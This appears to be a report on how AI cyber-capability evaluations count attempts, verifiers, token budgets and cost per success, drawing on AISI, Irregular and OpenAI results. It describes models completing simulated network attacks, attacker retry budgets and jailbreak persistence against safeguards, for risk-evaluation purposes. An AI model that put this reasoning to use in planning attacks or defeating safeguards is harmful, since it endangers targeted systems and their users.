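Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if no one could tell which attempt that was. On competition mathematics, Brown and colleagues also tried to pick one answer from all of a model's attempts without using the answer key. They tried taking the most common answer, taking the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and combining the two methods. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly with any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

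Voting stops improving because more attempts only make it clearer which answer is most common. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, a vote among 20 attempts could still be right, but a vote among 10,000 will almost certainly be wrong. On such a problem, extra attempts raise coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, but lower the chance of choosing the right answer by vote.

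A right answer can win a vote without a majority, because wrong answers often differ from one another. In Bay and Yearick's records, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet voting got 45% of all the problems right. Voting levelled off there after about 64 attempts, while coverage kept rising to 88%. On almost half of the problems, the model produced a right answer that the vote did not select.

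A subskill that works 1% of the time therefore needs a verifier, meaning a test, program or person that can tell success from failure.

### What false alarms do to a rare success

Suppose a fraction p of all attempts are right, and a verifier accepts every right one. It also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, which is its false-alarm rate. Out of N attempts, pN are right and (1 − p)N are wrong. The verifier accepts all pN right answers and (1 − p)fN wrong ones, so the share of accepted answers that are right is

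p / (p + (1 − p)f)

At a 1% success rate, 10,000 attempts produce 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. A verifier with a 1% false-alarm rate accepts 99 of the wrong ones, so about half of the answers it accepts are right. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it accepts 990 wrong ones, and only about 9% of the answers it accepts are right.

| Success rate per attempt | Share right if f = 10% | Share right if f = 1% | Share right if f = 0.1% |
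|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

As a rule of thumb, at least half of the accepted answers are right only if the verifier's false-alarm rate is no higher than the model's success rate, so tasks with rarer successes need a more accurate verifier.

More attempts don't raise this share. If both rates are 1%, an actor who uses the first accepted answer will be right only about half the time, however many attempts they can make.

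That ceiling applies to someone who must commit to a single answer. An actor who can try accepted answers one after another will eventually reach a right one, but false alarms slow them down. They will try (1 − p)f / p wrong answers for every right one, which is about one if p and f are both 1%, and about ten if the false-alarm rate f is 10% and p is still 1%.

Verifiers also reject some right answers, which is usually less serious than accepting wrong ones because the actor can produce more. A verifier that rejects half of the right answers doubles the number of attempts needed, and in the example with both rates at 1% it lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 50% to 34%. If the actor has only one attempt, however, it cannot replace a right answer that the verifier rejects. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* describes a coding agent that repaired 32.5% of software faults when it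 submitted its only attempt unchecked, but only 25.1% when an AI verifier could veto the repair.

If two checks make independent mistakes and each accepts 10% of wrong answers, only 1% of wrong answers will pass both. AI judges can fall well short of this. In the same paper's data on competition mathematics, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges, and replacing one judge's verdict with the majority verdict of nine made almost no difference to the share of problems solved. On a set of hard science questions, the majority verdict added 4.8 points when the model had 64 attempts. *FUSE* (2026) offers a way to combine imperfect verifiers without correct answers to calibrate them, and notes that a verifier can be strong on one question and weak on another.

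### How low is the ceiling in practice?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling using short programming problems, including the 164 that Chen and colleagues had used. They treated each problem's original tests as the verifier, so a model could retry until its program passed. They then ran many more tests to see which of the passing programs actually worked.

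Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, for example because the programs mishandled unusual inputs or ran too slowly on large ones. As a result, even with unlimited retries, many weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models.

Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for mistakes. A working program earned one point, a faulty program that passed lost four, and giving up scored zero. Under this scoring, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. Easy problems produce a working program early, so the programs that first pass after many attempts come mostly from hard problems, where they are more likely to be faulty. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

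The right penalty depends on who is trying. A company that ships faulty software may lose much more than it gains from a working program. Someone who can discard a failure and try again has a penalty near zero, and when the penalty is zero, there is no reason to stop early under Stroebl and colleagues' measure. For some models, such as Code Llama, the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was low.

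*Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, published two years later, measured how often a wrong program passes the original tests. This false-alarm rate rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The result is compatible with that of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured how often a passing program is wrong. A strong model's wrong programs pass more often, but it can write so few of them that a larger share of its passing programs are right. For example, if a weak model with the 1.5% rate is right 10% of the time and a strong model with the 31% rate is right 90% of the time, the formula above gives 88% of the weak model's passing programs as right and 97% of the strong model's.

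An evaluator therefore can't measure a verifier's false-alarm rate once and reuse it for the next model. For verifiers that give a score instead of a pass or fail, resetting the pass mark for each model removed the difference between models.

The ceiling also matters less when there are few attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that false alarms can lower the chance of success by at most the number of attempts times the average false-alarm rate. With 20 attempts and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the loss is at most two percentage points.

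False alarms can even help someone who has many problems to choose from and a limited total budget. In simulations for *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), one method kept working on hard problems when its verifier made no mistakes. False alarms let it move on sooner, so at some budgets it solved more problems overall with a verifier that made mistakes.

### One hundred searches for a known flaw

In May 2025, the software researcher Sean Heelan described running OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on about 3,300 lines of code from the Linux operating system (*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*). Heelan had already found a serious flaw in that code by hand, so he could recognise a correct report.

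The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no flaw in 66. Another 28 reports described flaws that did not exist. These counts add up to 102, which Heelan does not explain. Of the 36 reports of a flaw, 8 (22%) were right. In the formula's terms, the success rate was 8% and the false-alarm rate about 30%.

Someone who wanted a 95% chance of at least one correct report would need 36 runs. They could expect about three correct reports and ten false alarms. An expert could plausibly read through them all, but a novice might not be able to tell the correct reports from the false alarms.

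When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines of code at once, the model found the known flaw in only one run out of 100. At that rate, a 95% chance of finding it at least once would take about 300 runs. Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to useless ones at about 1 to 50, so although extra runs cost little, reading the reports takes a lot of work.

However, one of those runs produced a report of a different flaw, which Heelan had not known about and which turned out to be real. An evaluator who counted only rediscoveries of the known flaw would have scored that run as a failure. Some of the earlier reports also proposed a better repair for the known flaw than Heelan's own. He admitted that with so many false alarms, he might not have read each report closely enough to notice the better repair.

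The success rate depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the known flaw in 3 runs out of 100, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. In a reply to a reader, Heelan wrote that it wouldn't matter if 99% of a model's output were nonsense, as long as there was some way to verify the output. Researchers can often verify a suspected software flaw by trying to trigger it on a private copy of the program.

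### Quick checks and slow ones

Formal proof comes closest to having a perfect verifier. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the proof is correct, so a model can fail thousands of times and the checker will still identify the one success. The user only has to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

Tests for ordinary software are quick but less reliable, and they can both pass incorrect programs and reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the faults in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different verdicts on the same program. Of 122 programming-contest problems, 35 had tests that rejected programs listed as correct. To solve those problems, a model had to write a correct program that also happened to produce the particular output the tests required.

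Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose are even harder to check, because each one can take an expert's time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses AI to do part of the checking. One component breaks a proof into pieces and suggests errors, and another checks whether each suggested error is real. The aim is to catch more of the wrong proofs, which is the priority when correct ones are rare.

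AISI has found that in cyberattack tests, too, extra computation helps little where feedback is weak. Feedback in laboratory work is often both weak and slow, since a result can take days and may not show what went wrong.

Slow feedback hinders attempts made one after another more than attempts made at the same time. Suppose an actor needs 300 attempts. If each result takes a minute, they can make the attempts in sequence in five hours and adjust their method along the way. If each result takes two weeks, the same sequence takes more than 11 years. The actor could instead start all 300 at once and have every result in two weeks. But they would need materials for all 300 at the start, they couldn't use one result to improve the other attempts, and they wouldn't notice a mistake common to all of them until the end.

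## How should an evaluation count attempts?

How an evaluation should count attempts depends on who will make them. Pass@1, the average success rate of single attempts, suits someone who will run a model once and needs it to work. It can badly understate how much the same model could help an attacker who is willing to keep trying. Evaluators can cover both cases by publishing the number of runs at each task, the number that succeeded, and the total cost, including failed runs.

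### Running a model once

*Beyond Pass@k* argues from the ordinary user's position. An engineer doesn't run a coding agent fifty times on the same task and pick the best result. Each run may involve dozens of steps, cost real money, and leave changes that someone has to undo. If the agent succeeds 2% of the time, the engineer should look for a better one, so a pass@1 of 2% is the right result to report to them.

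By contrast, someone looking for a flaw in a private copy of a program has a 95% chance of at least one success in 150 runs of the same agent, if the runs are independent and they can recognise a success.

A reader can convert the success rate for one attempt into the rate for repeated attempts, or the reverse, on a single task, but not for an average over many tasks, because the average doesn't show how the successes are spread across them. So an evaluator worried about persistent attackers has to measure repeated attempts directly.

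### Estimating pass@k from ten runs

Suppose an evaluator runs a model ten times on one task, and it succeeds three times. The obvious way to estimate the chance of at least one success in five attempts is to put 30% into the simple formula, which gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 83.2%.

Chen and colleagues, who tested repeated attempts at short programming problems, used a different estimator. With n runs and c successes,

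pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula takes every possible set of k runs from those the evaluator recorded and works out what share of the sets contain a success. Ten runs contain 252 sets of five. Only 21 of those sets consist entirely of failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%.

The simple formula gives estimates that are too low on average, because seeing too few successes lowers the estimate by more than seeing too many raises it. If the true success rate were 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 83.2%, but evaluators who each made ten runs and used the simple formula would get 76.0% on average. Chen and colleagues' estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average would be exactly the true value of 83.2%.

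The pass@k estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be far off. After ten runs, the estimated pass@5 is 0% with no successes, 50% with one, 78% with two and 92% with three, so one lucky run can raise it by 50 percentage points. Most of these errors cancel when results are averaged over several hundred tasks, but they don't cancel when the evaluation concerns a single dangerous task.

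Ten runs also leave a lot of doubt about the success rate itself. After three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. At the bottom of that range, five attempts would have a 29% chance of at least one success, and at the top, 99.5%. That spread is far wider than the difference between 83.2% and 91.7%, so more runs would help the evaluator much more than a better formula would.

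The estimator also can't be used for more attempts than the evaluator made, so pass@100 takes at least 100 runs.

*Beyond Pass@k* describes a worse mistake, in which evaluators run an agent once and treat each test of its code as a separate attempt. Two agents might each submit one program that passes 40% of its tests. If the first program faces ten tests and the second faces five, this method gives the agents pass@5 scores of 97.6% and 100%, although neither program works. Tests of one program are not independent, because they share its faults. In a small trial on five real software faults, an agent's repairs passed 80% of the tests on average, but it fully fixed only one fault.

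### What a success costs

Pass@k leaves out the price of the k attempts. Irregular therefore proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. It gives two cases from its tests of a leading model:

| Task | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
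| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model succeeds more than twice as often at the network task, but each success there costs over four times as much. For an attacker short of money, the other task is therefore more feasible, despite its lower success rate. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a task as practically solved when a model has a slim chance of success at a manageable cost.

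Expected cost is an average, and an unlucky attacker will pay more. For a 95% chance of at least one success, an attacker would need to budget about $670 for the encryption task and $2,850 for the network task, roughly three times the expected cost in each case. Turned around, $1,000 buys 262 attempts at the encryption task, with a 99% chance of at least one success, but only 24 attempts at the network task, with a 64% chance. (All these figures assume independent attempts.)

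Successful runs cost less than the average run because the model stops once it reaches the goal, while a failing run can continue until it hits the evaluator's limit. Irregular allowed 100 steps on the encryption task and 1,000 on the network task, so the $965 partly reflects the choice of limit. If every successful run at the network task had cost $10 or less, an attacker who stopped each run at $10 would pay only about $240 per success. The $10 figure is a guess, because Irregular gives only the average cost of a successful run. But the example shows why the company dislikes arbitrary step limits and would rather base the cutoff on what the relevant attackers can afford.

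A cost based on very few successes is also uncertain. Irregular doesn't report the number of runs for either case, but one success in 24 would give almost exactly the 4.16% in the table. The 95% confidence interval for that success rate is about 0.1% to 21%. At $40 a run, the expected cost per success could then be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

Irregular is thinking of attackers outside government who have limited resources, target many systems and need only some of their attacks to work. Skilled, well-funded groups can already mount complex attacks on chosen targets. The company worries that AI could let much less capable people do so at scale, and many of them could afford an operation that costs $100 or even $1,000. Cost is a less useful measure when a state-backed group attacks one sensitive system, because the group may care more about a high chance of success within a few attempts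 than about the price.

The measure can also detect progress that a success rate misses. For example, a new model might succeed as often as the old one but cut the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $1,000.

Irregular acknowledges several limits:

- Attackers may not pay what the evaluator paid. Someone who has invested in good tools may pay less per attempt, while a novice who can't reproduce the evaluator's set-up may pay more.
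- Prices change. A success that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so evaluators should repeat their tests or report tokens as well as dollars.
- Live systems have defences and monitoring that test systems often lack, which affects both the odds of success and the cost.

Irregular recommends adding a margin to the risk calculation to allow for attackers who get more out of a model than the evaluators did. It doesn't say how large the margin should be.

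### Nine scenarios out of ten, and none out of seven

Irregular later tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Its tests included CyScenarioBench, a suite of ten long attack scenarios with many stages. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's average success rate was 59%, but it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. The average is the relevant figure for someone who can run each scenario only once, while the number of scenarios solved at least once is more relevant for an attacker who can keep retrying.

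The two measures also show different amounts of progress. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 27%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it solved six of the ten scenarios at least once. With Astra, the average more than doubled, while the number of scenarios solved at least once rose by half. If each scenario counts equally, Sol succeeded about 45% of the time on the scenarios it could solve at all, and Astra about 66%, so Astra was also more reliable on the scenarios it could solve.

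Solving a scenario "at least once" means little without the number of attempts, which Irregular doesn't give. Astra never solved one scenario. If it made three attempts, its true success rate there could still be as high as 63%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. After 20 failed attempts, the limit would be 14%.

An average can obscure where failures occur, as it does in Irregular's set of 22 shorter tasks. Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It succeeded on every run of the network attack tasks and the tasks about finding and exploiting flaws, so both unsolved tasks must be in the third category, evasion, where Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%. Retries can't improve Astra's results in the first two categories, and in evasion they could help only on the tasks it solves some of the time.

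FrontierCyber is a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest tier, Elite.

OpenAI says that tier has only seven challenges, so the score of zero comes from a small sample. If these challenges are typical of very hard targets, the result is compatible with a model that would solve up to about 35% of such targets under the same conditions.

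Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but none of the seven Elite ones. If it were equally good at both, it would fail all seven Elite challenges only about 3% of the time, so this result is evidence that the Elite tier is harder for Astra.

The zero may not mark a lasting limit. OpenAI's experts gave Astra long runs against a widely used browser and an operating system, both with strong built-in protections. The experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the normal protections, so they had Astra adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained control of the operating system within 12 hours.

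These results don't contradict Irregular's, because the Elite targets may be harder than OpenAI's and the test conditions differed. Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, while OpenAI allowed web access and up to 64 helper agents. Astra can defeat well-protected software even though it solved no Elite challenge, so Irregular's result applies to the model with the tools and budget it had, rather than to the model alone.

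### How developers report attempts

AI developers release most major models with a system card that describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for Astra uses several ways of counting attempts, sometimes for quite similar tests.

In ExploitBench, a model gets five attempts to turn each of 41 known browser flaws into a working attack. If any attempt achieves full control, OpenAI gives full credit. Otherwise, it combines the partial progress from all five. Astra scored 100%. In the sentence announcing this result, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions only "a 100% score", which a reader could easily take to mean that the model never fails.

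OpenAI also warns that old flaws in the training data may have inflated the score. On one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled and used a different one. This is a fair objection if the aim is to measure skill, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, as long as the target still had it. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for Sol on a newer version of the test that uses only flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

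The reporting is clearer for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze, Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. OpenAI adds up the tokens from all four attempts, so the reported usage includes the retries. If Sol's attempts had been independent and the challenges equally hard, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts, so most of its first-attempt failures were on challenges that retries didn't help with.

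OpenAI already counts attempts as an attacker would when it tests Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Given n attempts, Astra passes only if it withstands all of them. A model that resisted 99% of independent attempts would have a 37% chance of withstanding 100 of them. OpenAI treats persistence as central to these attacks on the model, but the same document accounts for it much less consistently when someone uses the model to attack something else.

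Costs are harder to find. According to the system card, Irregular estimates that a successful solution with Astra costs about a third as much as with Sol, if both models charge the same per token. This ratio doesn't show whether a success costs $10 or $10,000. It is also unclear which cost is meant. Irregular's own account describes successful runs as cheaper, which doesn't necessarily mean that the expected cost per success is lower. For the encryption task, a successful run cost $2.87, while the expected cost per success was $224.

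More complete reporting is possible. Irregular points out that Anthropic, in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported both the success rate and the average cost of an attempt for one cyber test, which is enough to work out the expected cost per success. OpenAI reported the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges in an update to its card for GPT-5.2. Irregular describes these as exceptions. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, an AI security-testing company also argues that the next tests should measure how much effort or cost an attack requires.

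Developers define the thresholds for adding safeguards mostly in words. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, which a model can meet either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a success rate, a number of attempts or a price, so OpenAI would have to decide whether a model that managed this once in 1,000 runs qualifies.

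Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives cost a larger role. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how evaluators studied past high-impact cyberattacks, estimated with experts what each step cost, and asked how much AI could reduce those costs. This is broader than Irregular's measure, which covers only the cost of running the model. It also suits long attacks better, because a model that makes one expensive step cheap may matter even if it can't complete the others.

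Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to leave a safety margin. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro received extra cyber testing because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that version adds "tracked capability levels", which trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical.

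An early warning is useful when success rates are low, because a 1% rate may be the first sign of a skill that will soon be dependable. But the warning's value depends on how many challenges and attempts it is based on. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that an earlier Google model crossed a cyber alert threshold on a test of eight challenges covering four skills. Solving one more challenge on a test that small raises the score by 12.5 percentage points, and an extra attempt at each challenge could easily be enough to do that.

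Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons between its own models. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it describes their cyber abilities as the strongest of any model it has released and reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the card's cyber tests. Anthropic chose safeguards for Claude Sonnet 5 similar to those for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which are somewhat more capable at cyber tasks.

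Comparing a new model with the last one is a good way to decide whether it needs stronger protection, provided that both had the same number of attempts and the same budget. The comparison alone doesn't show what an attacker could do with either model for $1,000. If the older model's safeguards were too weak to stop someone willing to retry a few hundred times, a similar new model with the same safeguards will have the same problem.

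### Can k be too large?

Some objections to pass@k as a measure of risk are good ones. Lucky guesses inflated coverage in competition mathematics, and they can do the same in safety tests. OpenAI recently retired a test in which a model had to identify the only one of five proteins that would bind to a target. OpenAI had treated a score of 30% as a sign of concern. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time on one attempt, but it would be right at least once in two attempts 36% of the time, so it would exceed the threshold under pass@2.

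Guessing explains much less of a model's success in most tests of cyberattacks. On ExploitGym, for example, a model must break into a system and retrieve a newly generated code, which it could not guess in any realistic number of attempts. A second model checks that the first used the intended flaw.

A large k can also exceed any plausible attacker's budget. At Irregular's prices, the 10,000 attempts that Brown and colleagues allowed would cost about $38,000 on the encryption task and $400,000 on the network task. Repeated attempts also take time. OpenAI's browser test took 41 hours in total, so 100 such attempts would take more than five months unless the attacker had enough computing power to run several at once.

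The formula also leaves out defenders, so pass@100 can overstate an attacker's chance of success when someone would intervene before the hundredth attempt. A model gets all k attempts on a test system that nobody is watching, but on a live network the third failure might alert someone who prevents a fourth. The company that provides the model can also intervene. OpenAI, for instance, relies partly on blocks and account bans against people who repeatedly probe its models for dangerous biological information.

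These are reasons not to choose k arbitrarily. Pass@1 is also an arbitrary choice, since it assumes an attacker who gives up after one failure. An evaluator can start from a particular attacker, divide their budget by the cost of an attempt, and reduce the result if someone would probably stop them sooner. That might give a k of 262 for a criminal with $1,000 and a private copy of the software, and a k of two for a spy inside a closely watched network. The same model could be a serious danger in the criminal's hands and nearly useless to the spy.

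### What a report should state

The most useful thing an evaluator can publish is the number of runs and successes for each task. Readers can use these counts to calculate pass@k for any k up to the number of runs, see whether failures are concentrated on a few tasks, and judge how uncertain the results are, none of which they can do from an average alone.

Suppose evaluators report that a model solved a task in three of ten runs, that the ten runs cost $400 in total, and that they stopped any run that reached $50. The expected cost per success is about $133, but given the 95% interval for the success rate, it could be from about $60 to $600. Even that wide range is useful, because the 30% success rate alone wouldn't tell a reader whether a successful attack costs $10 or $10,000.

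The report also needs to describe how the evaluators recognised a success and whether an attacker could do the same. If the model received hints, special tools or human help, the total should include their cost, as Irregular recommends for unsolved tasks.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends stating the tools, skills and resources an attack requires and how capable the assumed attackers are, from novices to the most advanced groups. Evaluators should also state how many attempts those attackers could make before they ran out of resources or someone noticed.

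Finally, a report should state whether the developer's safeguards were switched on. As noze notes, OpenAI measured Astra's highest cyber scores without the safeguards that protect the public version. Those scores are the right ones for judging what the model can do, or what someone who stole it could do. An ordinary user would first have to get past the safeguards, which would take more attempts.

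## How much did extra attempts and computation change the results of cyberattack tests?

Larger budgets let AI models complete simulated attacks that they never completed under the usual limits. The gains AISI measured came from letting each attempt run longer, and nobody has compared longer attempts with more attempts as carefully. Newer models changed the results even more than larger budgets did. On AISI's hardest simulated network, one OpenAI model failed every time, while its successor succeeded in every run it finished.

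### A longer attempt or another one

An attacker with 100 million tokens can use them all in one attempt or split them among ten. In one long attempt, the model keeps all the information it has gathered about the network. Splitting the tokens prevents a mistake in one attempt from affecting the others.

Splitting a token budget across many attempts doesn't help if each attempt gets too few tokens to finish the task. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens per attempt. With a limit of 10 million, a hundred attempts would probably all fail, despite using up to a billion tokens in total.

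If short attempts sometimes work, the choice between many short attempts and one long one depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that might have a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The same 50 million tokens would allow 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance on every task, 25 attempts would solve about 72% of the tasks, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. But if the 5% came from a few easy tasks that the model always solves, the 25 attempts would still solve only 5%.

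McFadyen and colleagues did not test cyberattacks, but their comparison of one long run with ten shorter ones shows when splitting a token budget starts to help. When a model only had to answer a question, ten short attempts beat one long attempt even on small budgets, from about 23,000 tokens in total for medical questions and 219,000 for Humanity's Last Exam. When the model had to work inside a computer system, where its actions have lasting effects, the total had to reach somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens for command-line tasks, and between 23 and 30 million for repairs to large software projects, before splitting helped. On hard mathematics, three of the newer models solved fewer problems in ten short attempts than in one long attempt, even at the largest budget.

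An attack on a network also builds on the effects of earlier actions, so an attacker with a modest budget would probably do better with one long attempt, though this is only inferred from other kinds of work.

### Fifty million tokens per attempt

AISI carried out its first study, published in March 2026, with Irregular, the company that proposed measuring the expected cost per success. Each tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of its own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. Both also helped the models keep track of long attempts. AISI did this with a tool that condensed earlier work to fit in the model's limited memory.

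Evaluators previously had good reason to set low limits. Older models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly made their failed attempts longer. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved with 10 million tokens but were solved with 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues describe a suite of 71 such tasks, of which 8% would be about six.

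Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, each doubling adds about five points. The same gain therefore takes 2 million extra tokens when the budget rises from 2 to 4 million, but 25 million extra when it rises from 25 to 50 million.

Single attempts were still cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. Evaluations become expensive because they require many runs. At $10 each, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model. An attacker interested in only one task could make five attempts for $50.

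Raising the token limit on each attempt first lowers the expected cost per success and then raises it. Suppose tokens cost $1 per million, and an evaluator makes 100 attempts at similar tasks. Two would succeed after 2 million tokens, 18 after 10 million and four after 50 million, while the other 76 would never succeed.

| Limit per run | Successes in 100 runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
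| 2 million tokens | 2 | $200 | $100 |
| 10 million tokens | 20 | $984 | $49 |
| 50 million tokens | 24 | $4,184 | $174 |

The lowest limit stops most of the runs that would have succeeded, and the highest lets 76 runs continue that never succeed. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on their difficult tasks. AISI suggests looking for the low point to avoid overspending.

Stopping at the low point is sensible for estimating what a success costs, but it can mislead an evaluator who wants to know what is possible. In the example, it would make the last four tasks solved look impossible. Those successes cost $800 each, which may be a good price for an attacker who wants one particular target.

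The study had too few runs to give precise success rates. It also couldn't fully separate the models' own improvement from that of the software around them, although newer models gained more from large budgets even with the same type of software.

### From two hours to fourteen

AISI also measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Task length is AISI's estimate of how long a human expert would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

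In mid-2026, AISI estimated how this horizon depends on the token limit. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours for the strongest models, and from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours for another recent model.

The likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens even when everything goes well. AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, and tasks that take an hour needed millions. On the same trend, a week's work would need billions. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, but the trend means that a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

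The 14-hour estimate is shaky. AISI had earlier put the longest task in the suite at 12 hours, so the estimate probably comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the length of any task the models attempted. Only six tasks were estimated to take eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for them. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

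With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. AISI removed the limit, and that change alone was enough for the model to solve the sixth on every attempt too.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the previous year, the trend in AISI's estimates was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the smaller budget, they would double every two and a half months at the larger one. An evaluator who keeps the old limit to make results comparable may therefore notice a new ability later than an attacker does.

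### Where larger budgets did little

Outside cybersecurity, the results were mixed. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much more room than evaluators usually allow and measured how many more points they scored:

| Test | Top of the usual range | Largest budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
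| Command-line tasks (TerminalBench) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medical questions (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains were small, but the usual budgets for those tests were already large, and the researchers less than doubled them. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when comparing 1 million tokens with 10 million. A large budget therefore helps with software, but evaluators were already allowing most of what the models could use. AISI adds that results from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models on long software tasks, suggest that the gains from very large budgets may not hold for all such work.

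On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. But splitting that budget into ten separate attempts raised the share of questions with at least one above-median answer from 50% to 78%. The models could produce better answers by starting again rather than working longer on the same attempt, though someone would still have to pick out the good one.

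Cyber tasks were among those most affected by limits on attempts and computation. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on short hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The models had an advantage because they received feedback during the test on whether they had succeeded. Attackers often get similar feedback, for example when they try a stolen password.

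### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Short challenges test one skill at a time. To test whole attacks, AISI builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The model starts with access to the network.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports 3 successes in 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. The model completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Many of the failed attempts therefore made substantial progress, which matters if an attacker can keep it.

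Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

AISI then tested a newer version of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI points out that large improvements can come from a later version of an existing model, not only from a new model.

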